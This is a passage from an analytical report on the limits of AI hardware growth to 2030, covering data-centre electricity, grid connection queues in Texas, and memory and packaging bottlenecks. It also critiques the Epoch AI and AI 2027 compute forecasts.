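The conversion formula can also quickly test published claims. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports that over 80 GW of data-centre capacity could come online in the United States by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running at full power all year would use only 701 TWh. The figures are consistent if the 80 GW excludes cooling and the sites run at full power all year, which is unlikely.

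### From the chip to the site

A site needs much more power than its chips alone. Epoch AI has broken this overhead into three multipliers, based mainly on Nvidia's GB200 systems. Applied to the older H100, they give:

| What the figure includes | Multiplier | Watts per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | | 700 |
| The server around it | 1.53 | 1,070 |
| All computing equipment, including network switches | 1.14 | 1,220 |
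| The whole site, including cooling and electrical losses | 1.4 | 1,710 |

Companies and analysts use "1 GW data centre" in two senses. Such a site could hold about 585,000 H100s if the gigawatt covers the whole site, or about 820,000 if it covers only the computing equipment. The chips themselves account for about 40% of the whole site's power.

The last multiplier is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Epoch AI's value of 1.4 applies when the equipment runs at its maximum. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates an annual average of about 1.14 for American sites that run AI. The peak value is appropriate for sizing a grid connection, and the annual average for estimating energy use.

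Epoch AI used the same approach for the whole world. It multiplied the rated power of each type of AI chip by the number sold through 2025 and by an overhead factor of 2.5, which gave a total of about 30 GW if every chip ran at full speed at once. The IEA's average of 18 GW for AI-focused sites is lower partly because chips don't always run at full speed and partly because fewer chips were in use for most of 2025 than in December.

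Multiplying a stock in H100-equivalents (H100e) by 1.7 kilowatts gives a similar answer for 2025, about 26 GW for 15 million H100e. This shortcut becomes less accurate over time because AI hardware is becoming more energy-efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. After four years at that rate, each H100e would need only about 440 watts.

### Rated capacity and average draw

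Utilities have to plan for the most a site may draw, even if it rarely draws that much. Epoch AI's 2024 study of growth to 2030 gathered estimates that American data centres use 40–60% of their rated capacity on average. They were drawing a little over 20 GW, which implied a rated capacity of 33 to 50 GW.

For AI servers, the average depends on how busy they are and how much they draw while idle. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the Berkeley Lab study, use this formula:

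average power = (busy power × share of time busy) + (idle power × share of time idle)

Take a server rated at 10 kilowatts that draws 8 when busy. The 8 is invented, but the other inputs are the study's assumptions for 2030:

| Use of the server | Busy | Idle draw | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 2 kW | 6.8 kW |
| Inference, main case | 20% | 2 kW | 3.2 kW |
| Inference, high case | 30% | 3 kW | 4.5 kW |

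Inference servers are often idle because operators install enough of them for the busiest hours. The assumptions about these servers rest mostly on conversations with people in the industry, since almost nobody has published measurements. Some of those people thought idle servers might draw as much as half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly.

To estimate national energy use, Smith and colleagues count the servers shipped, remove those that have reached the end of their life, multiply the rest by their average power, and add storage, networking and cooling. The result for the United States is 192 TWh in 2024 and 649 TWh in 2030. They then assume that data centres use half of the grid capacity they request. The table applies the same rule to their alternative scenarios:

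| Scenario for 2030 | Energy | Average power | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 649 TWh | 74 GW | 148 GW |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | 66 GW | 132 GW |
| 15% more custom chips, such as TPUs | 664 TWh | 76 GW | 152 GW |
| AI chips last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | 67 GW | 135 GW |
| Busier inference servers with a higher idle draw | 782 TWh | 89 GW | 148 GW |

In the last scenario, energy use rises by a fifth but the grid connection stays the same, because the same equipment is used more. The grid figures depend heavily on the assumption that data centres use 50% of their connection capacity. If they used 70%, as many are trying to do, the main case would need 106 GW of grid connections instead of 148 GW.

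The study's range for all uncertainties combined is 521 to 843 TWh. It does not model limits on power supply, and it assigns all of the world's custom AI chips to the United States because there are no data on how many go elsewhere.

The Berkeley and IEA projections don't fit together well. If American data centres used 649 of the world's 950 TWh in 2030, the rest of the world would use about 300 TWh, compared with roughly 250 in 2025. The IEA probably expects less growth in the United States, where in 2025 it projected use of about 430 TWh. The projections differ even though, as *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) points out, the IEA's 2025 report extended Berkeley Lab's method to the world. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about how many servers and chips will ship.

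### The power needed for one training run

A single training run uses a small part of all AI electricity. Training Grok 4, a large model that xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of that year's total for AI-focused data centres. But a training run draws its power all at once, often at one site. The power it needs is

site power = training compute ÷ (length of run × operations per second per watt)

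Training Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It ran on 16,000 H100s with a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the chips achieved about 40% of their peak. The site needed 27 megawatts of power.

Epoch AI's 2024 study scaled this up to the on-trend run of 2030, with its 5,000-fold increase in compute. Power would grow much less, for three reasons. Hardware efficiency had been improving by 28% a year, which would make chips about four times as efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the operations per watt. And runs would last three times as long, or about 216 days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

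27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.7 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 GW |
| Training compute grows 3-fold a year instead of 4-fold | 1.0 GW |
| Training compute grows 5-fold a year | 22 GW |
| Hardware efficiency improves by 40% a year | 3.0 GW |
| Hardware efficiency does not improve | 23 GW |
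| Developers keep using 16-bit numbers | 11 GW |
| Runs lengthen by only 10% a year | 9.6 GW |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 GW |
| Chips achieve 50% of their peak speed instead of 40% | 4.5 GW |

The growth rate of training compute affects the forecast most because any error in it compounds for six years. Extending a training run reduces the power it draws but not the energy it uses. The 2030 run would use up to 29 TWh whether it drew 5.7 GW for 216 days or 17 GW for 72 days.

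Epoch AI revised the projection in 2025 in *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation. By then, the largest training runs needed more than 100 MW, and their power demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI concluded that growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year was likely, which would bring the largest run to 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The range is fourfold because the two growth rates differ by a factor of 1.3, which compounds over five years.

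The higher rate comes mainly from slower growth in the length of training runs. Runs had been getting 26–50% longer each year, but many now exceed 100 days, and developers don't want to spend a year on a model that better methods may overtake. The white paper forecasts growth of 10–20% a year from now on. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40%, the power needed grows 2.3-fold a year when runs lengthen by 40% a year, and 2.8-fold when they lengthen by 15%. Developers might also respond to shorter runs by using less compute, which would reduce the power needed.

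More recent figures fall within this range. In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says that training a leading model could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year. Record computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, and dividing this by the growth in power gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found by comparing chips.

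### AI's total demand in 2030

The total power demand of all AI data centres is less certain than the demand of one training run. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the power available to AI by subtracting other uses from American data-centre capacity. If capacity grew by 15% a year from 40 GW, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, of which one developer might use 8 GW for a training run. The amount left for AI is sensitive to the growth rate. It would be about 11 GW at 10% a year and about 60 GW at 20%.

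The 30 GW estimate already looks low. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power, its share of the chips sold through 2025 would need about 22 GW at full speed.

Ostrovsky gives a trend-based figure of 100 GW for American AI data centres by the end of the decade. The Berkeley study implies a similar figure. AI servers account for 55% of its 649 TWh, which, with cooling, means an average draw of about 46 GW and a grid connection of 93 GW. Ostrovsky compares the 100 GW with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. If the 100 GW is a rated capacity, like Epoch AI's other totals, this comparison overstates AI's demand, because data centres use less than their rated capacity on average.

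Chip sales imply faster growth in power demand. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the rated power of the chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. American AI chips would then need 100 GW by the middle of 2028 and almost 400 GW by the end of 2030, up from 22 GW at the end of 2025. American power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. A forecast that extends the trend in chip sales to 2030 therefore assumes that the power supply will expand far more than any of these studies project.

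### Where more power could come from

Developers can use spare capacity on the existing grid, wait for new plants and lines, or build their own supply. Most of the lead times below come from Epoch AI's 2024 study. The xAI example is from Ostrovsky, and the 2026 figure for grid equipment is from *Thinking fast, building slow*, a study by the insurer Allianz.

| Source of power | Lead time | Main difficulty |
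|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on the grid | No new power station needed | Sites must cut their use at peak times |
| On-site gas turbines | 122 days for xAI's 140 MW; under 2 years for an ordinary gas plant | Pollution, pipelines, turbine supply |
| Solar | Under 2 years | No output at night |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years on average | Long queues |
| Power station above 3 GW | About 5 years | Few under construction |
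| Transformers and other grid equipment | Up to 2 years for transformers in 2024; several years for critical equipment in 2026 | Shortages |
| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years | Permits and politics |

Grids have spare capacity because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, at the right times. That cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. The extra 76 GW would cover most of the growth in AI demand to 2030, but operators haven't yet shown that they can make such cuts on a large scale. A cut at the wrong moment could interrupt a training run or leave users waiting, and utilities would need to trust that the cuts will happen. Early in 2026, the US Department of Energy used emergency powers to move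 data centres onto backup generators during peaks, according to Allianz.

On-site gas is the fastest way to add generation, and data centres have turned to it because they could not get grid connections quickly enough. xAI's turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose in nearby parts of Memphis, so other cities may not allow such a fast installation. A 1 GW site would also need seven times as much generation as xAI installed. The two-year figure for ordinary gas plants covers only construction, so any wait for turbines would add to it.

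Solar farms are quick to build but produce power for only part of the day, and current batteries run out after a few hours. If a data centre needed a steady 1 GW through a 14-hour night, a battery that can supply 1 GW for four hours would cover less than a third of the night. The developer would need three more such batteries, a grid connection or a gas plant. Solar can still reduce the gas burned during the day.

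Developers can also buy the output of an existing plant, which gives them a reliable supply but doesn't add to the total electricity supply. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 MW from a 2.5 GW nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Two utilities challenged the deal and tried to limit Amazon to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid.

### Connection queues and announced projects

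Before connecting a large data centre, a utility studies whether the local grid can serve it, and applications waiting for this study form a queue. The Texas queue held requests for 474 GW in July 2026, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The highest demand ever recorded on the main Texas grid was 91 GW, on 22 July.

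Data centres waiting for a grid connection in Texas total about 427 GW. Developers won't build anything close to this amount by 2030. Smith and colleagues expect the grid connections of all American data centres to grow by about 104 GW between 2024 and 2030, which is about a quarter of the Texas queue. The queue is 14 times the power needed to run every AI chip sold in the world through 2025.

Grid connection queues overstate demand partly because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but this won't reveal duplicates in other states. Developers also apply before they have customers, chips or financing, and they request more power than they will use on average.

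Texas has tried to discourage weak applications by requiring a deposit. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to provide $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July to enter the first group of studies. Under draft rules, a project that withdrew would get back a fifth of the deposit left after costs. For a 1 GW site the deposit is $50 million, or about 0.1% of Dylan Patel's $50 billion estimate for the finished data centre. This may deter speculators, but a large technology company could easily afford several deposits.

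A forecaster can discount a queue step by step. With invented shares, suppose that a third of the 427 GW remains after removing duplicates, that developers finish 30% of those projects by 2030, and that the finished sites draw half of what they requested. Then

427 × 1/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 21 GW of average demand

None of these shares is well known. Doubling the assumed completion rate would double the estimate, so queues are a poor basis for a forecast even after the correction.

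On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the grid-connection queue and halted approvals until it was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). More than 1,800 projects are seeking connections (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Each developer must disclose its owners, tax incentives, expected power and water use, and whether it will generate its own electricity. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, postponed its first group of studies. Officials said the pause could also affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

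The audit may remove many weak projects, but it also delays sound ones. A developer that has funding and has already ordered chips could lose four months or more. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid. The pause therefore gives developers another reason to build on-site gas plants.

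Forecasts should discount announced projects in a similar way. Allianz found that half of the 12 GW of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 had been delayed or cancelled. OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW projected by 2029. Six more sites were under construction, so the low figure reflects the programme's early stage more than a lack of real plans.

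### Will electricity limit AI before 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that power would probably limit the growth of AI training before chip production did. Others still see electricity as the main obstacle. Experts quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* stress timing and location. Power stations, lines and substations take years to build, whereas AI companies sometimes start using a data centre before the building is finished. An electricity expert told Fortune (2026) that the American industry was out of practice at building after 25 years of little growth in demand.

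Epoch AI has since become more optimistic. In its December 2025 newsletter, it argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and Ostrovsky expects that the United States will probably manage to supply the power AI needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion about growth to 2030, which also depends on developers finding the electricity.

The optimists mainly argue that power costs little compared with chips. Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of site power. Including the plants' running costs, a developer that paid for all its own power stations would spend about 20% more than on the chips alone. Epoch AI expected this extra spending to reach 40% by 2030, because each dollar spent on chips would buy hardware that needs twice as much power.

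A $50 billion data centre with a useful life of five years would waste about $10 billion for each year it waited for power, several times the cost of a 1 GW gas plant. Developers should therefore be willing to pay well above the normal price for turbines, or to use inefficient ones, if that brings a site online sooner.

This argument shows that developers can outbid other buyers of power equipment, but not that manufacturers can produce enough of it. If turbine and transformer factories are already at full capacity, a higher bid only gets one buyer equipment sooner by delaying another. AI could still grow this way for some years, as it has by taking wafers that would have gone to phones, but this would leave less power for other electricity users.

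Demand from those users is also growing. Smith and colleagues compare their projection with the official forecast for the American grid, which implies that demand outside data centres will rise by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030. Data centres would add 457 TWh, a third of the total increase. The expert quoted in Fortune puts their share at about half. Meeting the total increase would require an extra 158 GW of average output in six years, or 26 GW a year. During the gas boom of 2000 to 2010, the country added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year, but the average output of those plants was lower because they didn't run all the time. The expansion would therefore have to exceed that boom, unless the official forecast includes projects that nobody will build.

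Location matters less for AI than for most industries, since a data centre can go where power is available. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster, had about 5 GW of data-centre capacity in 2024 and might reach 10 GW by 2030, so it could hardly host a 10 GW training run. The largest American power station produces about 7 GW. Developers could instead split a run between distant sites connected by optical fibre, which would have to exchange updates to the model after every step. In Epoch AI's example, each exchange for a model with 16 trillion weights would take about five seconds over a single large network switch, too slow for the biggest runs. Using many switches in parallel would solve this at a modest cost. In a later report, Epoch AI laid out a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

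The evidence so far supports treating electricity as a cause of delay and extra cost rather than as a fixed limit. Developers have found ways to power sites of a few hundred megawatts in months. Nobody has yet shown that the same methods can supply the tens of gigawatts a year that the larger forecasts require. The delays that Allianz reports don't show whether electricity is a fixed limit, because projects can also be delayed by a lack of chips, money or local consent.

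A growing stock of chips without power would be stronger evidence of a power limit. Epoch AI's sales data can't be used to measure that stock directly, because they include chips that are not yet running along with those that are. But an analyst could compare the power needed by all the chips sold with the capacity of operating data centres. If the power needed kept growing faster than that capacity, chips would be accumulating in storage.

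## Combining the limits: which input binds, and how sure the answer is

The simplest way to combine the separate limits for each input is to take the smallest. If memory allows 6 million chips in a year, packaging 8 million and logic wafers 10 million, output is 6 million. This is exactly right only under four conditions, none of which fully holds in practice: every chip needs a fixed amount of each input, nothing can replace a scarce input, buyers can't get more of an input by paying more, and all the limits apply to the same date.

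### Where the smallest-limit rule breaks down

Designers can change how much of a scarce input each chip uses. Nvidia has considered shorter memory stacks for Rubin Ultra, which could let it build more systems from the same supply, according to Zonebourse's *Rubin Ultra rattrapée par les contraintes de mémoire, selon TrendForce*. In the example, cutting the memory in each chip by a third would raise the memory limit from 6 million chips to 9 million, but output would rise only to 8 million, the packaging limit. A cut of a quarter would also allow 8 million chips and would use all the memory. Total computing power would then rise by a third while total memory stayed the same, which helps training more than text generation.

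Nvidia may also reduce the ordinary memory in its servers. Barchart's *Memory Prices Heat Finally Reaches Nvidia* (2026) reports that an analyst at GF Securities expects the company to halve the memory attached to each of its Vera processors, from 1.5 TB to 768 GB. A model with a fixed bill of materials would not account for such changes and would underestimate output during a memory shortage.

Manufacturers can sometimes replace one input with another. The modeller can then add the two supplies, after weighting the substitute by how useful it is:

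effective supply = main supply + (usefulness × supply of the substitute)

If a 7 nm wafer is half as useful as a modern one, two of them count as one modern wafer. For packaging, the main substitute is Intel's EMIB technology. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees. Nvidia also sent some H200s to the packaging contractor Amkor. Customers may also be able to switch back to TSMC. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, indicated that the company would help customers whose supply from Intel fell short.

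Data-centre operators can also use extra chips to make up for a lack of electricity. When a chip runs more slowly, it can use a lower voltage, so its power use falls faster than its speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip limited to 70% of its normal power keeps 90% of its speed. Ignoring fixed overheads, a site could run 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as many chips on the same power and get 1.43 × 0.9 = 1.29 times as much computing power. The operator would have to buy 43% more chips for a 29% gain, which makes sense only if power is scarcer than chips.

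Buyers can also get more of an input by outbidding others. Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023, so Epoch AI thought it plausible that Nvidia could one day dominate TSMC's best production lines.

SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of phone makers' 3 nm wafers could make 700,000 extra Rubin chips, but those chips would need memory too. At 288 GB each, they would use about 200 million GB of HBM, or roughly 5% of the 2026 demand implied by SemiAnalysis's figures. Some of that memory could also come from consumer devices. If consumer shipments fell by 10%, the memory saved would equal nearly a third of HBM demand in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as consumer memory, so the same wafers would make only 8–11% more HBM.

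A memory shortage can ease the logic shortage. Expensive memory makes phones more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and phone makers need fewer 3 nm wafers. A model that estimates each limit separately leaves out this effect. It is harder to outbid others for electricity, because American regulators oversee what utilities charge.

The limits also have to apply to the same date. Suppose that packaging and memory each allow 6 million chips over a year, but at different times:

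| | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Second half | 2 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| Year | 6 million | 6 million | 4 million |

The annual figures suggest an output of 6 million, but factories can make only 4 million. If the order were reversed, with plentiful memory in the first half and plentiful packaging in the second, output would be 6 million, because manufacturers could store the spare memory for six months. They can't store unused time on a packaging line. A good model therefore uses quarterly or monthly figures and tracks stocks.

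### Combining uncertain limits

Each limit is uncertain, and the uncertainties combine in a way that is easy to get wrong. Suppose a forecast needs 100 million chips, and that packaging, memory and power each have a 50% chance of allowing that many. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If they always move together, the chance is 50%, because whenever one limit is high enough, the others are too.

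The same reasoning shows why a forecaster shouldn't use the smallest median as the median forecast. In the independent case, at least one limit is below 100 million seven times out of eight, so the median of the smallest limit is well below 100 million, even though every limit has a median of 100 million. That lower median is the number of chips that each limit has a 79% chance of allowing, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. The table assumes that each limit has an 80% chance of lying between 50 million and 200 million and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

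| How the three limits are related | Chance that all allow 100 million | Median of the smallest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 64 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 25% | 73 million |
| Always move together | 50% | 100 million |

With six independent limits of this kind, the median falls to 51 million. If a modeller splits packaging into steps such as substrates, bonding and testing, and treats them as independent, the forecast will therefore be lower even though no supply has changed.

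In practice, the limits on different inputs are partly correlated because they depend on the same investment. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia's deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical links, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. Several limits will rise together if Nvidia spends as planned, and all of them will be lower than expected if demand for AI drops and Nvidia cuts back. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion by late October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

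Other shared inputs push the limits in opposite directions. Logic and memory factories both need EUV lithography machines, and ASML can make only a limited number. A machine sold to a memory maker is not available to TSMC, so a higher memory limit may mean a lower logic limit. When one limit rises as another falls, the chance that all of them allow the target can be even lower than if the limits were independent.

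### Epoch AI's study of 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that electricity, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in each step of training) would each allow by 2030. Each estimate is a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
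| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run spread over several sites needs both power and fast links between the sites, so the model takes the smaller of those two limits. But a developer can choose between one site and several, so the model then takes the larger of the two options. In outline:

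power limit = max(one site, min(power across sites, links between sites))

largest run = min(power limit, chips, data, latency)

#### Chips

Epoch AI estimated that GPU production would grow by 30–100% a year, based partly on company forecasts. TSMC's forecast for AI servers implied volume growth of about 35% a year, and AMD's forecast for the market implied about 60%. Each year's chips would also be 44% faster than the previous year's. Epoch AI assumed that a single training run could use about 26% of the world's accumulated stock of chips for two to nine months.

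In the median case, one run would have 100 million H100e. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed for a little over four months (11 million seconds), they would perform

100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 11 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is more than four times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the growth trend in training compute would require. These 100 million H100e would all belong to one developer, whereas the 100 million needed for an on-trend run is the number the whole world would have to make. If the developer's chips are 26% of the world's stock, that stock would be about 385 million H100e.

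#### Data and latency

The range for data is so wide because the compute a run can use grows with the square of the data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and Epoch AI assumed that developers would use 20 tokens per weight. Therefore

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

This gives 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 400 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10³² with 20 quadrillion. Both figures are close to the study's own range. The 50-fold uncertainty about data leads to a 2,500-fold uncertainty about the size of the run.

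If training data is scarce, developers could also use existing models to write more. Epoch AI estimated that this would roughly double the compute needed for a model, but left the option out because the evidence was mixed.

The latency limit exists because some steps in training have to happen in sequence. A developer divides the data into batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers one at a time:

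minimum training time = time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In one of Epoch AI's examples, a model with 700 trillion weights trains on 14 quadrillion tokens, in about 233 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Epoch AI's scaling rule gives this model about 900 layers. At 120 microseconds per layer, each batch takes 0.11 seconds and the whole run takes nine to ten months. Extra chips wouldn't make it faster. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency is a limit for training runs far larger than today's.

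#### How likely was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP?

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible. This number is exactly in the middle of its range for power across several sites. If the middle is also the median, the chance that power allows such a run is only about 50%. Treating the other ranges as bell curves on a logarithmic scale gives a chance of about 84% for chips, 82% for data and nearly 100% for latency. If the limits are independent, the combined chance is

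0.50 × 0.84 × 0.82 ≈ 34%

If the limits always move together, the chance is 50%. The published ranges therefore support a chance between a third and a half, which is lower than "likely" suggests. If the limits are independent, the median of the smallest one is about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly half the headline figure.

However, Epoch AI made the power estimate deliberately cautious. It assumed no more growth than utilities and analysts were forecasting, although it thought a developer that planned three to five years ahead could get much more power. If three times as much power were available, the combined chance would be about 50% even if the limits were independent.

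In the model, Epoch AI gave growth in data-centre power and growth in GPU production a correlation of 0.5, because companies that invest heavily in chips are also likely to invest in power. Two other correlations look wrong as published. Epoch AI expected developers to train for longer if power or chips were scarce, so growth in either should be negatively correlated with training length, but both published correlations are +0.5. If the model's code also uses positive values, the ranges for power and chips are too wide.

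Another weakness is that the model limits GPU production to TSMC's total wafer output from all processes more advanced than 7 nm. This limit had no significant effect by 2030, but a 5 nm line can't make 3 nm chips, so one process can run short even when the total looks sufficient.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its hardware forecast, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, is simpler than Epoch AI's. It multiplies the growth in computing power per unit of chip area by the growth in the total area of AI chips produced:

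1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23

Dean rounds this to 2.25-fold growth a year, enough to bring the world's stock to 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The 1.35 extends a historical trend. Dean gets the 1.65 by assuming that packaging and HBM capacity will each double every year, then dividing by 1.2 because newer chips and taller memory stacks are harder to make.

The forecast lists yearly chip production and the total stock. Adding production to the 2 million H100e that Dean assumes existed before 2023, then subtracting the stock, shows how many chips must have been retired. All figures are in millions of H100e.

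| Year | Produced | Stock at year end | Implied retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 3 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

These retirements don't fit Dean's assumption that chips last about four years. By the end of 2026, only the 2 million H100e from before 2023 would be that old, but the table removes 5 million. It then removes none in 2027, when the chips made in 2023 should be retired. The final total is still about right, since production from 2024 to 2027 adds up to 101 million. The largest error is about 3 million in 2026, and some of it may be rounding.

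The result also barely depends on the scenario's dramatic assumptions about AI. Dean expects AI systems to help design chips in 2027, which raises that year's efficiency from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without this help, production would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million, and the stock would reach 95 million.

A more serious weakness is that the production forecast has no ranges. Packaging and memory both have a central growth rate of 1.65, and Dean uses 1.65 for the two combined. If each has an even chance of growing that fast and the two are independent, the chance that both do is 25%, so the central forecast for the pair should be somewhat lower.

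Dean's adjustment for memory may also be too small. The H100 has 80 GB of memory for its single logic die, while the B300 has 288 GB for two, or 144 GB per die. If memory per unit of chip area grew by 20% a year, HBM would limit growth in chip area to about 1.4-fold a year (2 ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.2).

The two models give very similar estimates of chip supply. The middle of Epoch AI's range for production growth is about 1.6-fold a year. With chips also getting 44% faster each year, total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year. Dean expects a wafer shortage to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Extending the forecast at that rate, with the same gains in efficiency, gives about 370 million H100e at the end of 2029. Epoch AI's study implies 385 million for 2030.

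This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models relied on the same company statements. TSMC planned to increase packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow by 60% a year. If those figures were wrong, both models would be wrong in the same direction. Both also pooled the 5 nm and 3 nm processes to assess wafer supply. Dean thought wafers "very unlikely" to limit production through 2027.

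The models disagree much more about electricity. Dean's chips would need about 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate was 30 GW for American AI data centres in 2030. Dean calculates power use after estimating the number of chips, so electricity can't limit the forecast. The only check is that AI would use about 3.5% of American generating capacity, which doesn't show whether data centres could get grid connections in time. Anyone who accepts Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate therefore has to reject Dean's forecast, even though the two nearly agree about what factories can make.

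### From a 90% share to a bottleneck

An input isn't necessarily a bottleneck just because AI companies use more than 90% of its supply, though analysts often call it one for that reason. AI companies would buy most of the HBM even in a glut, so the conclusion needs several further premises. The table tests those premises for HBM in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers bought 97% of the supply that quarter.

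| Premise | Evidence for HBM in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| The share is accurate | Fairly good: TrendForce's estimate for the whole year is 95% |
| Suppliers can't quickly make more | Good: all three makers had sold out |
| The other inputs could support more chips | Mixed: the designers used about 84% of packaging capacity, but the rest may not have been idle |
| Customers would have bought more chips | Likely: demand exceeded supply into 2026 |
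| Designers can't use less HBM per chip | True at first, but new designs can change this |

Together, the premises make a good case that memory was limiting production at the time.

A change in the share can be more useful than its level for identifying the limiting input. When TSMC opened new packaging lines in 2025, the four designers' share of packaging capacity fell to around 85%. If packaging had still been the limit, they would probably have filled the new lines. The fall suggests that something else had begun to limit them, and their share of HBM rose sharply at the same time.

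An input can be a bottleneck even when AI uses a small share of its supply, because other customers may be using the rest, as they were with advanced logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could outbid those customers without waiting for new factories. Getting more wafers this way becomes harder as AI's share of a particular manufacturing process approaches 100%.

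### Testing the rival claims of 2026

During 2026, analysts variously named packaging, memory, logic or power as the main limit on AI hardware. Prices, waiting times and idle capacity can help show which limit binds, but each can be misleading.

The relevant price is the cost of one more unit, which may be far from the average. Nvidia reserved memory with all three manufacturers before market prices jumped, its finance chief said in an interview covered by GameStar's *Nvidia-CFO zur Speicherkrise*. High market prices therefore reflect what latecomers have to pay, and Nvidia may have paid much less. For logic chips, by contrast, a severe shortage can raise prices only modestly, because TSMC decides which customers get scarce wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder.

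Waiting times can reflect duplicate orders as well as real need. Idle capacity is the most direct evidence of which input binds, because a binding input should leave some of the others unused. But suppliers rarely publish figures on idle capacity, and they avoid building capacity they expect to stand idle.

#### Packaging

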